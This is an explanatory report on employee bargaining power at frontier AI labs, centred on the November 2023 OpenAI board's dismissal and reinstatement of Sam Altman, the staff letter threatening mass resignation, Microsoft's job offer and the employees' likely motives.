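# Collective employee leverage at frontier AI labs after the November 2023 OpenAI letter

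## How OpenAI was governed, how its staff were paid, and what gives employees leverage

Collective employee leverage is the power of staff to change a decision by acting together, because their employer would lose something by refusing them. The best-known example at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, dates from November 2023. On 17 November, the board of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. About 95 percent of the staff threatened to resign, and within days the board took him back. Employees at OpenAI, Google and other labs have since tried to influence their employers, and sometimes governments, on matters from exit contracts to military work. They fairly clearly have some power, but it is much less clear whether they have used it for safety, the company's commercial interests, or loyalty to a boss and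 colleagues.

The events of 2023 are hard to understand without knowing that OpenAI's directors answered to no investor and that its staff held most of their pay in a form they could rarely sell.

### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had decided that this would take billions of dollars in computing and salaries, more than they could raise as a charity. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times their investment. All investors and employees also signed agreements accepting that the mission came first,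 "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake."

*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) traces how OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the group. The nonprofit owned a small management company, which ran both the capped-profit partnership and a further subsidiary in which Microsoft invested. A single board therefore directed the whole group, and its members owed their legal duties to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes. The subsidiary's operating agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation."

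Only a majority of OpenAI's directors could add or remove board members, whereas shareholders can vote out the directors of an ordinary company. *Non-profit motives*, an article published during the crisis, described OpenAI's board as "answerable only to itself". In early November 2023 the board had six members. Three were co-founders: Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president), and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo (head of the question-and-answer site Quora), Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur), and Helen Toner (of Georgetown University). Four votes made a majority, so the outsiders could remove Altman if one co-founder joined them.

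None of the three outside directors held equity in OpenAI, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced Altman's departure. This was deliberate, as the 2019 rules allowed only a minority of directors to have a financial stake, and only those without one could vote on decisions where the mission and investors' interests might conflict. The outside directors could therefore make a decision that wiped out billions of dollars of other people's wealth without losing any of their own, and without necessarily breaching a duty.

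Microsoft had invested roughly $13 billion and owned 49 percent of the subsidiary, yet it had no seat on the nonprofit's board. It got a non-voting observer only after the crisis. Jan-Erik Asplund of the research firm Sacra nonetheless judged it the most influential stakeholder. Asplund explained in *OpenAI governance by force* that OpenAI had raised about $13.3 billion on its way to $1 billion of annual revenue, was still losing money, and needed a rich partner to keep going. Fortune (2023) suggested during the crisis that OpenAI's success might undo its unusual structure, which was under strain from the scale of investment its technology had attracted. The board had all the formal authority, but it depended on money, computers and people that others could take away.

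OpenAI changed this arrangement in October 2025, when the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints and removes the company's directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the change took effect the Foundation held 26 percent of the new company, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. All of them now own ordinary stock.

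### Units and tender offers

In 2023 OpenAI's staff held profit participation units, which were claims on the company's future profits, instead of ordinary stock. Business Insider described a typical package as a salary of $300,000 plus about $500,000 a year in units. Asplund, an investment researcher, gave a higher estimate for technical staff of $925,000 or more, with about a third of it in cash. By either account, units made up well over half of the pay.

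Employees of a listed company can sell their shares on any trading day, but OpenAI was private, so its staff had to wait for a tender offer to turn their units into cash. In a tender offer, the company finds investors who agree to buy at a set price. The company decides who may take part and how much each person may sell, those people choose whether to sell, and the investors pay them. Fortune (2024) reported that in the December 2024 sale, the Japanese group SoftBank offered $210 a share for up to $1.6 billion of stock, and that roughly 400 current and former employees could sell, provided they had received their stock more than two years before. If they sold the full amount, they would receive about $4 million each on average.

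CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported that OpenAI was unlikely to go public or be acquired soon, because it had no stock market listing in view and had become too expensive to buy. That left share sales as the only near-term way for employees to turn their equity into cash. By mid-2024, there had been three rounds in the nine years since the company's founding. The first took place in mid-2021. The second ran from April to June 2023, at a price that implied a valuation of about $27 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*. The third, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion, was in preparation when the board dismissed Altman. OpenAI told staff that it would try to hold a sale about once a year, depending on company and market conditions.

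The rules also favoured people who stayed. CNBC found that in at least two rounds, current employees could sell up to $10 million of units and former employees only $2 million. Former employees also usually had to wait months longer to sell. People who had left for a competitor sold through separate private deals. OpenAI said this was because the law requires it to give every seller in a tender the same information, some of it commercially sensitive. That may well be right, but an employee considering an offer from a rival would still have noticed the difference in treatment.

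Startups use share sales to retain talented staff without going public, as Fortune (2025) noted of a later OpenAI round. In August 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of stock from current and former employees, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. Equity pay weakens employees' leverage by making it expensive for any one person to quit. But it also strengthens their leverage by tying everyone's savings to the same company staying intact, so a decision that endangers the company gives nearly all of the staff the same grievance at once.

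### Exit, voice and the threat to leave

The usual terms for how people respond to a grievance come from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he argued that members of a declining organisation have two basic responses, which are to leave (exit) or to stay and object (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and so gives them a reason to try objecting first.

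Hirschman saw that exit and voice can undermine each other. In one of his examples, the Nigerian railways kept performing badly despite competition from trucks, because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the most, had switched to trucks. Similarly, if the researchers at an AI lab who worry most about safety resign one at a time, management could hear less objection after each departure. But management also loses little by ignoring employees who cannot leave. Employees are in a stronger position when they stay and object but are able to leave.

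Whether a threat to leave moves an employer depends partly on the employee's outside option, economists' term for what the person would get by leaving, such as a job at a rival. A good outside option helps make the threat credible, meaning the employer believes the person would carry it out. The threat's effect also depends on replaceability, which is how quickly and fully the employer could fill the gap.

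Employees also have more leverage when they leave together, because the damage can grow faster than the number of people who leave. Suppose ten engineers keep a training run going on chips that cost a lab $1 million a day. If one resigns, the other nine know the system and can cover, so the lab might lose two days, or $2 million. If all ten leave at once, nobody is left to teach the system to new people. If it then takes four months to hire a new team and restart the run, the chips sit idle for 120 days and the lab loses $120 million, sixty times what it lost from one resignation.

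A rough rule follows. An employer that cares only about costs should give in when

p × L > C

where p is the probability it assigns to the staff actually leaving, L is what it would lose if they did, and C is the cost of granting the demand. If the lab in the example thinks there is a one in four chance that all ten engineers mean it, its expected loss is $30 million, and it should accept any demand that costs less than that. A lone engineer who is believed to the same degree can extract at most $500,000. Good outside options raise p. Easy replacement lowers L.

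The rule is crude (it ignores, for instance, the worry that giving in once will invite the next demand), but it shows what was unusual about OpenAI. L and C are losses to whoever makes the decision, and for a typical board they are mostly financial. OpenAI's outside directors had no money at stake, so a threat to the company's value could influence them only if it also threatened the mission or something else they cared about.

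### The case for AI workers' power before 2023

The idea that AI researchers could use their scarcity for ethical ends long predates the OpenAI crisis. Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gave the fullest statement of it in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). The paper opens with a 2019 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, who said that researchers should "vote with their feet" because they were scarce and each therefore had a lot of power.

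Belfield argues that workers have bargaining power when they can harm an employer that refuses their demands and can themselves withstand the effects of not reaching a deal. AI labs rely on highly skilled people who are hard to replace, and they cannot operate with only a few staff. Their products need constant maintenance, so management cannot sit out a dispute by selling stockpiled goods. Many of the big firms also sell to the public and have a reputation to protect. AI workers seemed willing to act together because they had come up through the same few conferences and adopted the same norms. Belfield also identifies two limits on their power: technology companies lack unions, and widespread non-disclosure agreements keep people quiet even after they leave.

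His evidence that AI specialists were scarce was mostly their pay. Those with little or no industry experience were earning $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Estimates of the talent pool's size were much less helpful, since the ones he cited ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people. His evidence that specialists were willing to leave was a small British survey in which 16 percent of people in AI had quit a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all tech workers. That gap is striking if it holds up, but the survey provides no evidence that any employer changed course because people quit.

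The rest of the evidence was a run of episodes from 2018:

- About 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in April against Project Maven, under which the company supplied AI to the Pentagon. In June Google said it would not renew the contract.
- Fifty researchers pledged to boycott the South Korean university KAIST over suspected work on autonomous weapons. KAIST soon clarified that it would not do such work.
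- Some 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out in November over sexual harassment, which contributed to the end of forced arbitration for full-time staff.

Employees at several companies also objected to contracts with US immigration agencies, and there Belfield reported no clear success.

These cases show that staff protest can come before a change of policy, but they are weaker evidence that bargaining caused the change. The KAIST boycott fits the bargaining explanation best, because the signatories made a specific threat, set a condition for lifting it and got a quick answer. Even so, a university that never meant to build weapons gives up little by promising not to. With Maven, the fear of losing engineers is hard to separate from the fear of bad publicity, and Belfield's own point about consumer-facing firms somewhat supports the publicity explanation.

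Belfield's main doubt was whether employees' power would last. Universities were training more people, and newcomers might not share the outlook of the small community that had organised the early protests. If labs moved from research towards routine implementation, they might also need less skilled staff. He quoted two anonymous Google employees campaigning against Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, who called fighting one bad project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole."

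The argument has another gap, which matters more for what came later. Being scarce and hard to replace gives researchers leverage whatever cause they use it for. If they can force a company to drop a weapons contract, they can use the same power to protect a share sale or rescue a popular boss. Belfield's hope that they would use it ethically rested on the culture of the field around 2020, when AI labs were far smaller and much less money was at stake.

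### Four questions for each case

To judge an episode, a reader needs to know four things: what the staff asked for, what they threatened, if anything, what they obtained (as distinct from what management announced), and what else could explain the result. Many open letters contain no threat, in which case p in the rule above is close to zero and the letter has to work by persuasion or embarrassment. The employer may already have been planning the change, or a customer, a regulator or a large investor may have pushed for it in the same week. In November 2023 Microsoft offered jobs to the employees who were threatening to resign, so OpenAI faced pressure from its staff and its largest investor at the same time.

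## The November 2023 letter and the five days that reversed the board

On Thursday 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document that ended Sam Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Sutskever provided the fourth vote, joining the outside directors Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. They told Murati that night and Altman at noon on Friday. By the following Tuesday night, Altman had his job back and three of the four directors who had signed were leaving the board.

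Much of what the public knows about those days comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, another co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft for abandoning the nonprofit's mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. The jury rejected the suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). By then, many of the participants' private messages were public and most of the main figures had testified.

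The exhibits were a partial selection meant to support Musk's claims, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that went through more than 200 of the documents. The witnesses also had their own interests. Sutskever owned about $7 billion of OpenAI stock, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Satya Nadella ran Microsoft, a defendant, and Toner was explaining her own vote. The text messages are better evidence than the testimony because the senders wrote them before anyone knew the outcome.

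### The dismissal and the first resignations

When OpenAI dismissed Altman on 17 November, the only reason it gave was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in their work. The announcement included no examples.

The directors did have examples. At the other directors' request, Sutskever had written a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site that covered the trial. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the memo was 52 pages long and that, by some accounts, Murati had supplied much of the material, including screenshots and records of text messages. The alleged lies and omissions concerned OpenAI's safety processes, Altman's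 stake in its startup fund and the release of products. For example, Toner and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told the directors had materially strengthened the directors' own concerns.

Sutskever told the court that he had been considering his doubts for about a year. The board carried out its decision in less than a day. No one had asked Microsoft's opinion, and Murati called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, only 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. Scott wrote to colleagues that Murati "sounded like she had been run over by a truck".

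Brockman lost his position as chairman in the same announcement but was supposed to keep his job. He resigned within hours, writing to the staff, "Based on today's news, I quit" (Fortune, 2023). Three senior researchers followed him that day: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Szymon Sidor, who had been at OpenAI for seven years; and Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating potential risks from AI (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

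These four resignations came before the staff letter and before any public offer from Microsoft. Other employees were also threatening to leave before the letter was written. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of them had contacted Altman and Brockman, "expressing loyalty to them, and saying they will resign".

### Microsoft prepares a place for the staff to go

On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By the evening Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer, had the papers ready for a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. (for Responsible Artificial Intelligence). Microsoft could file them as soon as the Washington state office opened on Monday. Smith offered to fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and Altman acknowledged the offer.

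Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, which GeekWire described as enough to match the employees' pay and unvested equity. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, reported a higher figure of up to $29 billion from Nadella's testimony. Spread evenly over OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, the lower figure comes to about $32 million each, though actual packages would surely have varied widely.

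Nadella said he made the offer because people were already planning to leave. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reported his testimony that he feared a mass departure, which would hurt both companies, and did not want recruiters to hire the employees away. In his deposition he called hiring them "definitely not my preferred thing" but better than watching them go to a competitor. According to Courthouse News, he also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or going to Google or to Musk's AI company, xAI. On this account, the staff's threat to leave led to Microsoft's offer, which then made the threat easier to repeat because anyone who resigned from Sunday night onwards could join Microsoft.

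While Microsoft's lawyers worked, the directors negotiated with Altman over his return. On Sunday he came to OpenAI's headquarters and posted a photograph of himself wearing a visitor's badge. D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to accept a new board arrangement, but Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected D'Angelo's version and that it was time to prepare a "plan b". Murati, still interim chief executive, had meanwhile rehired Altman, and she told him that D'Angelo knew.

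The talks failed on Sunday evening, and the directors told the staff that Altman would not return. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. In a statement, they called Altman's dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI".

Toner blamed Murati for part of this failure. She testified that Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" its decision before she would continue as interim CEO, and did not see that her own support could have done that. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also said Murati showed no interest in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in the firing.

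Hours after the board's decision, Nadella announced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. He did not promise everyone a job. That wider promise first appeared in the staff's letter, whose signatories wrote that Microsoft had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". The promise seems to have been genuine. Nadella testified that he had offered jobs to any OpenAI employee who left, and Altman and Taylor thanked Microsoft's executives in their messages to staff after the crisis. Altman wrote that the executives "were ready to welcome all of us". Somebody in touch with Microsoft must have passed the assurance to the people who wrote the letter.

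### What the letter demanded

Some staff stayed up through Sunday night debating what to do. Dozens posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on the social network X, a sentence that expressed solidarity and fairly summarized their bargaining position. The letter became public on Monday 20 November, and the magazine WIRED printed its full text that day in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*.

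The signatories wanted all the current directors to resign after appointing two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstating Altman and Brockman. Taylor was a technology executive close to Altman, and Hurd was a politician who had sat on OpenAI's board.

The letter made its threat in two sentences that do not quite match. The signatories first wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, and later wrote "We will take this step imminently, unless" the directors met the demands. Press accounts often shortened this to a threat to quit, which is reasonable, but the wording did not commit anyone to resigning, because "may" left each person free to stay and "imminently" set no date. An employee could sign on Monday and still have a job, a salary and all their profit participation units on Tuesday. Pachocki, Madry and Sidor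 had gone much further by resigning.

Most of the letter consisted of accusations against the board:

- The way the directors had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board had "jeopardized all of this work".
- They had never provided written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests.
- They had negotiated in bad faith with the company's leadership.
- They had replaced Murati within two days, against the company's interests.
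- They had told the leadership that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

The two sides could read the remark in the last accusation very differently. To an employee, it sounded like an admission that the directors did not care what happened to the company. But the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission, which could conceivably require them to let the company fail. The remark is shocking only to someone who assumes that the mission cannot succeed without the company, as the signatories clearly did. They wrote that the directors' conduct had "undermined our mission and company".

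The signatories objected to the board's process and the lack of evidence, but did not claim that Altman had been candid. They mentioned safety once, in the opening paragraph, writing that OpenAI's work on AI safety and governance "shapes global norms". They demanded only a change in who ran the company and who supervised its leaders, and made no demands about pay or how OpenAI should build or test its models.

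### The count, and Sutskever's signature

The first figure came from the technology journalist Kara Swisher, who wrote in a post reproduced by Tech Monitor that 505 of 700 employees had told the board to resign. Early reports, such as InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, used that number. The total passed 600 during the day, and by 5:10 pm Eastern time WIRED put it at 738 out of around 770. Published figures for the final total range from 745 to just over 750. By any of these final totals, no more than about 30 people had not signed by Monday evening.

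The increase in signatures is more informative than the final number. About 230 people, nearly a third of the company, signed between Swisher's count and WIRED's. By then the letter had majority support and reporters were covering it live, so an outsider can infer less about how angry employees were from these signatures than from the first few hundred.

Sutskever was the most surprising signatory. By 10:45 a.m. Eastern time on Monday, Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) had reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he was threatening to quit unless the board resigned. He was still on the board, so he was demanding his own resignation too. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote on X shortly before the letter came out.

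Sutskever's signature was also at odds with the signatories' complaint that the directors had given them nothing in writing, because he had himself written a 52-page memo on the subject. Murati, the letter's first signatory, had reportedly supplied much of the memo's material. The board's case rested largely on what the two of them had told it, but most of the people who signed below them must not have known this. They were siding with executives they trusted against the board.

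In her deposition, Murati stood by her criticisms of Altman but described them as "completely management related". She may well have thought both that he managed badly and that firing him overnight would wreck the company, and those views are consistent. But hundreds of employees were deciding whom to believe that Monday, and knowing that history would have been useful to them.

### How far leaders organised the letter

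Before the trial, the usual picture of the letter was of a spontaneous revolt. Murati's messages complicate it.

Murati and Altman exchanged 78 texts between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Altman asked whether things were moving in a "directionally good or bad" way, and Murati answered "Sam this is very bad", a line that Fortune (2026) said inspired countless memes. Altman also asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Murati replied that it "wouldn't matter". She wrote that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want Altman's "hand on agi".

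Early on Monday she was more hopeful. She texted Scott at Microsoft that they were "close to having the board resign". "For real this time?" Scott asked. "It seems so," she answered, adding that Sutskever had "signed our petition". Later that morning she asked Nadella for a public statement of support for the team, explaining that it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk).

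Altman therefore knew about the letter before it went to the board, and he treated its timing as something to discuss with Murati. Murati called it "our petition", signed it first and kept Microsoft informed of its progress. Her request to Nadella suggests she saw a danger in the threat she was helping to make. If frightened employees began accepting offers from other labs, OpenAI would lose them whatever the board decided.

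The text of the letter supports the same conclusion. It mentions OpenAI's leadership four times and describes its private talks with the directors, including one side's proposal and the other's reply. An ordinary engineer would not have known these things, so somebody who had been in the negotiations, or had heard about them from a participant, must have helped draft the letter.

This evidence is limited because the messages Field quotes do not identify who drafted the letter, and none shows Altman or Murati asking an employee to sign. Murati's prediction that the letter "wouldn't matter" would also be odd if she were directing a pressure campaign. Altman told her that night that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps". The resignations on Friday, the "whole horde" of the weekend and the all-night debates on Sunday show that many employees were upset before they had anything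 to sign.

The anger was probably the staff's own, since executives could not have made several hundred people willing to leave. But the executives did much to turn that anger into an ultimatum through the offer of 770 jobs at Microsoft, which the staff could not have arranged themselves.

This makes the letter an unusual example of employee power. In the Google protests of 2018, staff organised against their management, whereas at OpenAI staff and managers together opposed the four directors. An employee who signed was opposing the people with formal authority over the company but agreeing with her own boss, and probably with her boss's boss. That is much safer than signing a letter against one's chief executive, so the episode is a limited guide to cases in which management is the target.

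Murati spoke more openly about her role at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco in June 2026. She said that once she realised the board's decision might be catastrophic for the company, she felt she had to act quickly, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reported her remarks in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). She did not discuss the letter there, but her account fits better with her having led the effort to bring Altman back than with her having followed the staff.

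### The settlement

Murati was optimistic on Monday morning, but a resolution took about another day and a half. The directors held out through Monday, and on Tuesday 21 November the two sides mostly negotiated over who would replace them.

In a thread of text messages, Altman, Nadella, Scott and Smith discussed 14 possible directors, by WIRED's count. GeekWire published most of the names after the court unsealed them. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, who had sat on Amazon's board, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Scott called Greene a "strong strong no". Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined OpenAI's board the following year.

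Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that OpenAI's board was free to ignore Microsoft's suggestions. He also denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. Musk's lawyers asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in AI safety. He answered that he had not thought safety was the problem. In his view, the board lacked the maturity to make sure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up", and he called its handling of the firing "amateur city".

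By the evening Altman was proposing a board of Taylor, D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman would return as chief executive but without a board seat. Smith worried that Summers was too "mercurial" to be put in charge of Altman's future. Altman replied, "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether the Microsoft executives could accept the proposal. Nadella asked for Summers's telephone number. OpenAI announced the agreement late that night, by then 22 November on the east coast.

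The staff got most of what they had asked for:

| Demand in the letter | Result |
|---|---|
| All four directors resign | Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left. D'Angelo stayed. |
| Two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor became chair and Summers joined. Hurd did not. |
| Reinstatement of Altman and Brockman | Both returned to their jobs, but neither returned to the new board. |

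The settlement also included an independent review of the events and a non-voting Microsoft observer on the board, neither of which the letter had mentioned. D'Angelo kept his seat, which is the clearest sign that the directors still had some bargaining power. Nobody could legally force the four directors to leave, and Taylor later testified that the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one.

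Two of them have since explained under oath why they gave way. Sutskever feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". He still thought there were good grounds for the firing, since a company whose executives lack correct information cannot reach "any grand goal". But he said his fellow directors were inexperienced, had rushed and had relied on "legal advice that wasn't very good".

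Toner put more weight on Microsoft's offer to hire everyone. She testified that it "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. It also "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together, which gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Her account suggests that Murati was wrong when she told Altman that the directors did not care whether everyone quit, or that they soon began to care.

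Nearly everyone at OpenAI had threatened to leave, but nobody had to carry out the threat, and almost everyone who had already left returned. Pachocki, Madry and Sidor came back, Murati went back to being chief technology officer, and Altman told the staff that "we didn't lose a single employee".

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the promised review. On 8 December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, though not a full report.

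The lawyers traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors. They concluded that the board's public statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and reasons. The directors had expected the firing to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning the main people affected, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The lawyers found that the board had been within its "broad discretion" to fire Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

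The summary supports one of the staff's complaints, that the process was hasty, and Sutskever testified to much the same two years later. It gives less support to either side on the underlying dispute. The finding that Altman's conduct did not "mandate" his removal means that the directors had a choice, but leaves open whether they chose well. The summary also does not state whether Altman had misled the directors, which the staff had complained they were unable to judge.

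The lawyers also found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. This finding is the most relevant to whether the staff overturned a decision made for the sake of safety, but the trial evidence complicates it. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of creating an environment unfit for building AGI safely, and the deceptions he and others alleged included some about OpenAI's safety processes. The two accounts can both be true, because the directors could have distrusted what Altman told them about safety without thinking any particular product dangerous. But the summary alone suggests that safety had little to do with the decision, which is hard to believe given the memo.

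The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his seat as a director. It also elected three new members, including Desmond-Hellmann, and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors.

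## Why almost all of the staff signed

In an October 2025 deposition in the Musk case, lawyers read Sutskever a newspaper's claim that he had expected employees to cheer Altman's dismissal. He said he had not expected them to cheer, but had not thought they would "feel strongly either way" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). Within four days of the dismissal, 747 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might leave over it.

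Employees may have signed for money, out of loyalty to Altman or to one another, out of anger at a decision nobody had explained, or because they believed the mission needed the company to survive. One person could easily have had several of these motives. Colleagues and managers may also have pushed employees to sign, and signing carried little risk because the letter didn't bind anyone to resign.

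### The $86 billion share sale

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their profit participation units. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading a tender offer that valued the company at $86 billion, about three times its valuation in the sale that spring. On the day the letter became public, Fortune (2023) reported that the offer would close in early December and that the buyers had not yet wired the money. It described the deal as "as good as dead" unless Altman came back.

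Thrive had agreed on its price when OpenAI still had its leaders and researchers. By Monday, Altman and Brockman had left and most of the researchers were threatening to follow. Asplund tied the growth of the staff's equity directly to Altman's skill at raising money. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, already described the units as "now worthless".

OpenAI did not publish what each employee stood to make, so these figures are estimates. Sohail, in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, put a usual equity package at $2 million over four years, plus a base salary that typically started at $300,000. If an employee was granted that package at the spring valuation of about $27 billion, had since earned a quarter of it, and the units rose in line with the company's valuation, that quarter would have grown from $500,000 to about $1.6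 million, and the full package from $2 million to about $6.4 million. This is rough because the units had capped returns and did not have to track the headline valuation, but it suggests that an ordinary engineer could lose more than a million dollars.

It is unclear how much of that anyone could have turned into cash in December. Only people who had held their stock for more than two years could take part in the sale a year later. If a similar rule applied in 2023, recent hires had little or nothing to sell, and they stood to lose mostly the paper value of their units.

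One former employee who signed the 2023 letter has said that the money mattered. In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers wrote to California's attorney general to defend the company's restructuring plans (OpenAI, 2025). They complained that a coalition of Californian nonprofits had reduced the staff's support for Altman to a "cash grab", and said there was "zero support for that outrageous claim". *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (Lovely, 2025) published the contents of OpenAI's letter and the former employee's response, which called the denial "bullshit and a blatant lie". "People had millions of dollars on the line, myself included," the former employee wrote, adding that colleagues had asked one another many times, on Slack and offline, "how does this affect the tender".

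OpenAI's lawyers denied that money was the sole motive, which is what they took the coalition to mean, while the former employee insisted that it was a motive. Both can be right, though "zero support" is hard to defend when a signatory says otherwise.

Money is a poor explanation for some of what happened. Brockman, Pachocki, Sidor and Madry resigned on the Friday, before Microsoft had publicly offered anyone a job, and former employees could usually sell far less in a tender than current ones. Sutskever had a large stake and voted for the dismissal anyway. Asked whether he had worried about his equity on the Saturday after the firing, he testified, "I was not concerned." (His lawyer would not let him tell the court what it was worth.)

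The sale, the third of three rounds CNBC had counted by mid-2024, went ahead after Altman returned. This is consistent with staff having signed for the money, but it is weak evidence. Altman's return would have saved the sale whatever their reasons for signing, and it saved the sale equally for people who had not signed.

### A decision without reasons

The staff also had an ordinary workplace grievance, because the board had removed their chief executive on a Friday afternoon and explained it only with a sentence about candour. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* says the directors rushed because they expected, correctly, that Altman would fight. They did not plan for what followed, including the employees' "utter incredulity" and the problem of having told them so little.

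Sutskever sent his memo only to the three outside directors, by disappearing email, because he worried it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions to remove him, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". This secrecy may have been the only way to get the vote through. But it meant that when employees asked for evidence on Saturday, the directors had a document they had never prepared for anyone else to read, and Murati, the source of most of its screenshots, had not publicly supported them. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, the board never persuaded executives and employees that Altman should go.

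Anger helps to explain why people with no great love for Altman signed. It also fits the text of the letter, which is mostly a list of complaints about the directors. But it explains the signatories' demands less well. People furious at being kept in the dark might be expected to ask for an explanation, an inquiry or new directors. The signatories did ask for new directors, but they also asked for Altman's return, without requiring that anyone first find out whether the board had been right about him.

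In *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership*, Abrams and Williams (2023) interpret the episode as solidarity with Altman combined with a loss of trust in the board. The two are difficult to separate because the directors had left employees only one way to express either.

### Altman, colleagues and the survival of the company

Some staff were clearly loyal to Altman himself, and those who offered to resign over the first weekend said so. But not everyone who supported his return had confidence in him. The former employee who wrote to Lovely said that many colleagues "didn't really trust Sam even back then" and believed the choice was between signing and "the company dying". Murati and Sutskever both signed, although both had given the board material against him.

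There is less evidence that staff signed out of loyalty to colleagues, though dozens of them posted a slogan about OpenAI's "people" that did not mention Altman. Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing* summarises Brockman's account, in which staff cancelled their Thanksgiving plans and gathered in backyards around the Bay Area to organise, and so many tried to sign at once that Google Docs briefly crashed. Brockman is not a neutral witness, since the letter demanded his reinstatement, but people do not usually give up a family holiday only to protect the value of their shares. The Guardian quoted an OpenAI researcher who wrote on X that everyone was united and that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern", which could express loyalty, a forecast or a threat.

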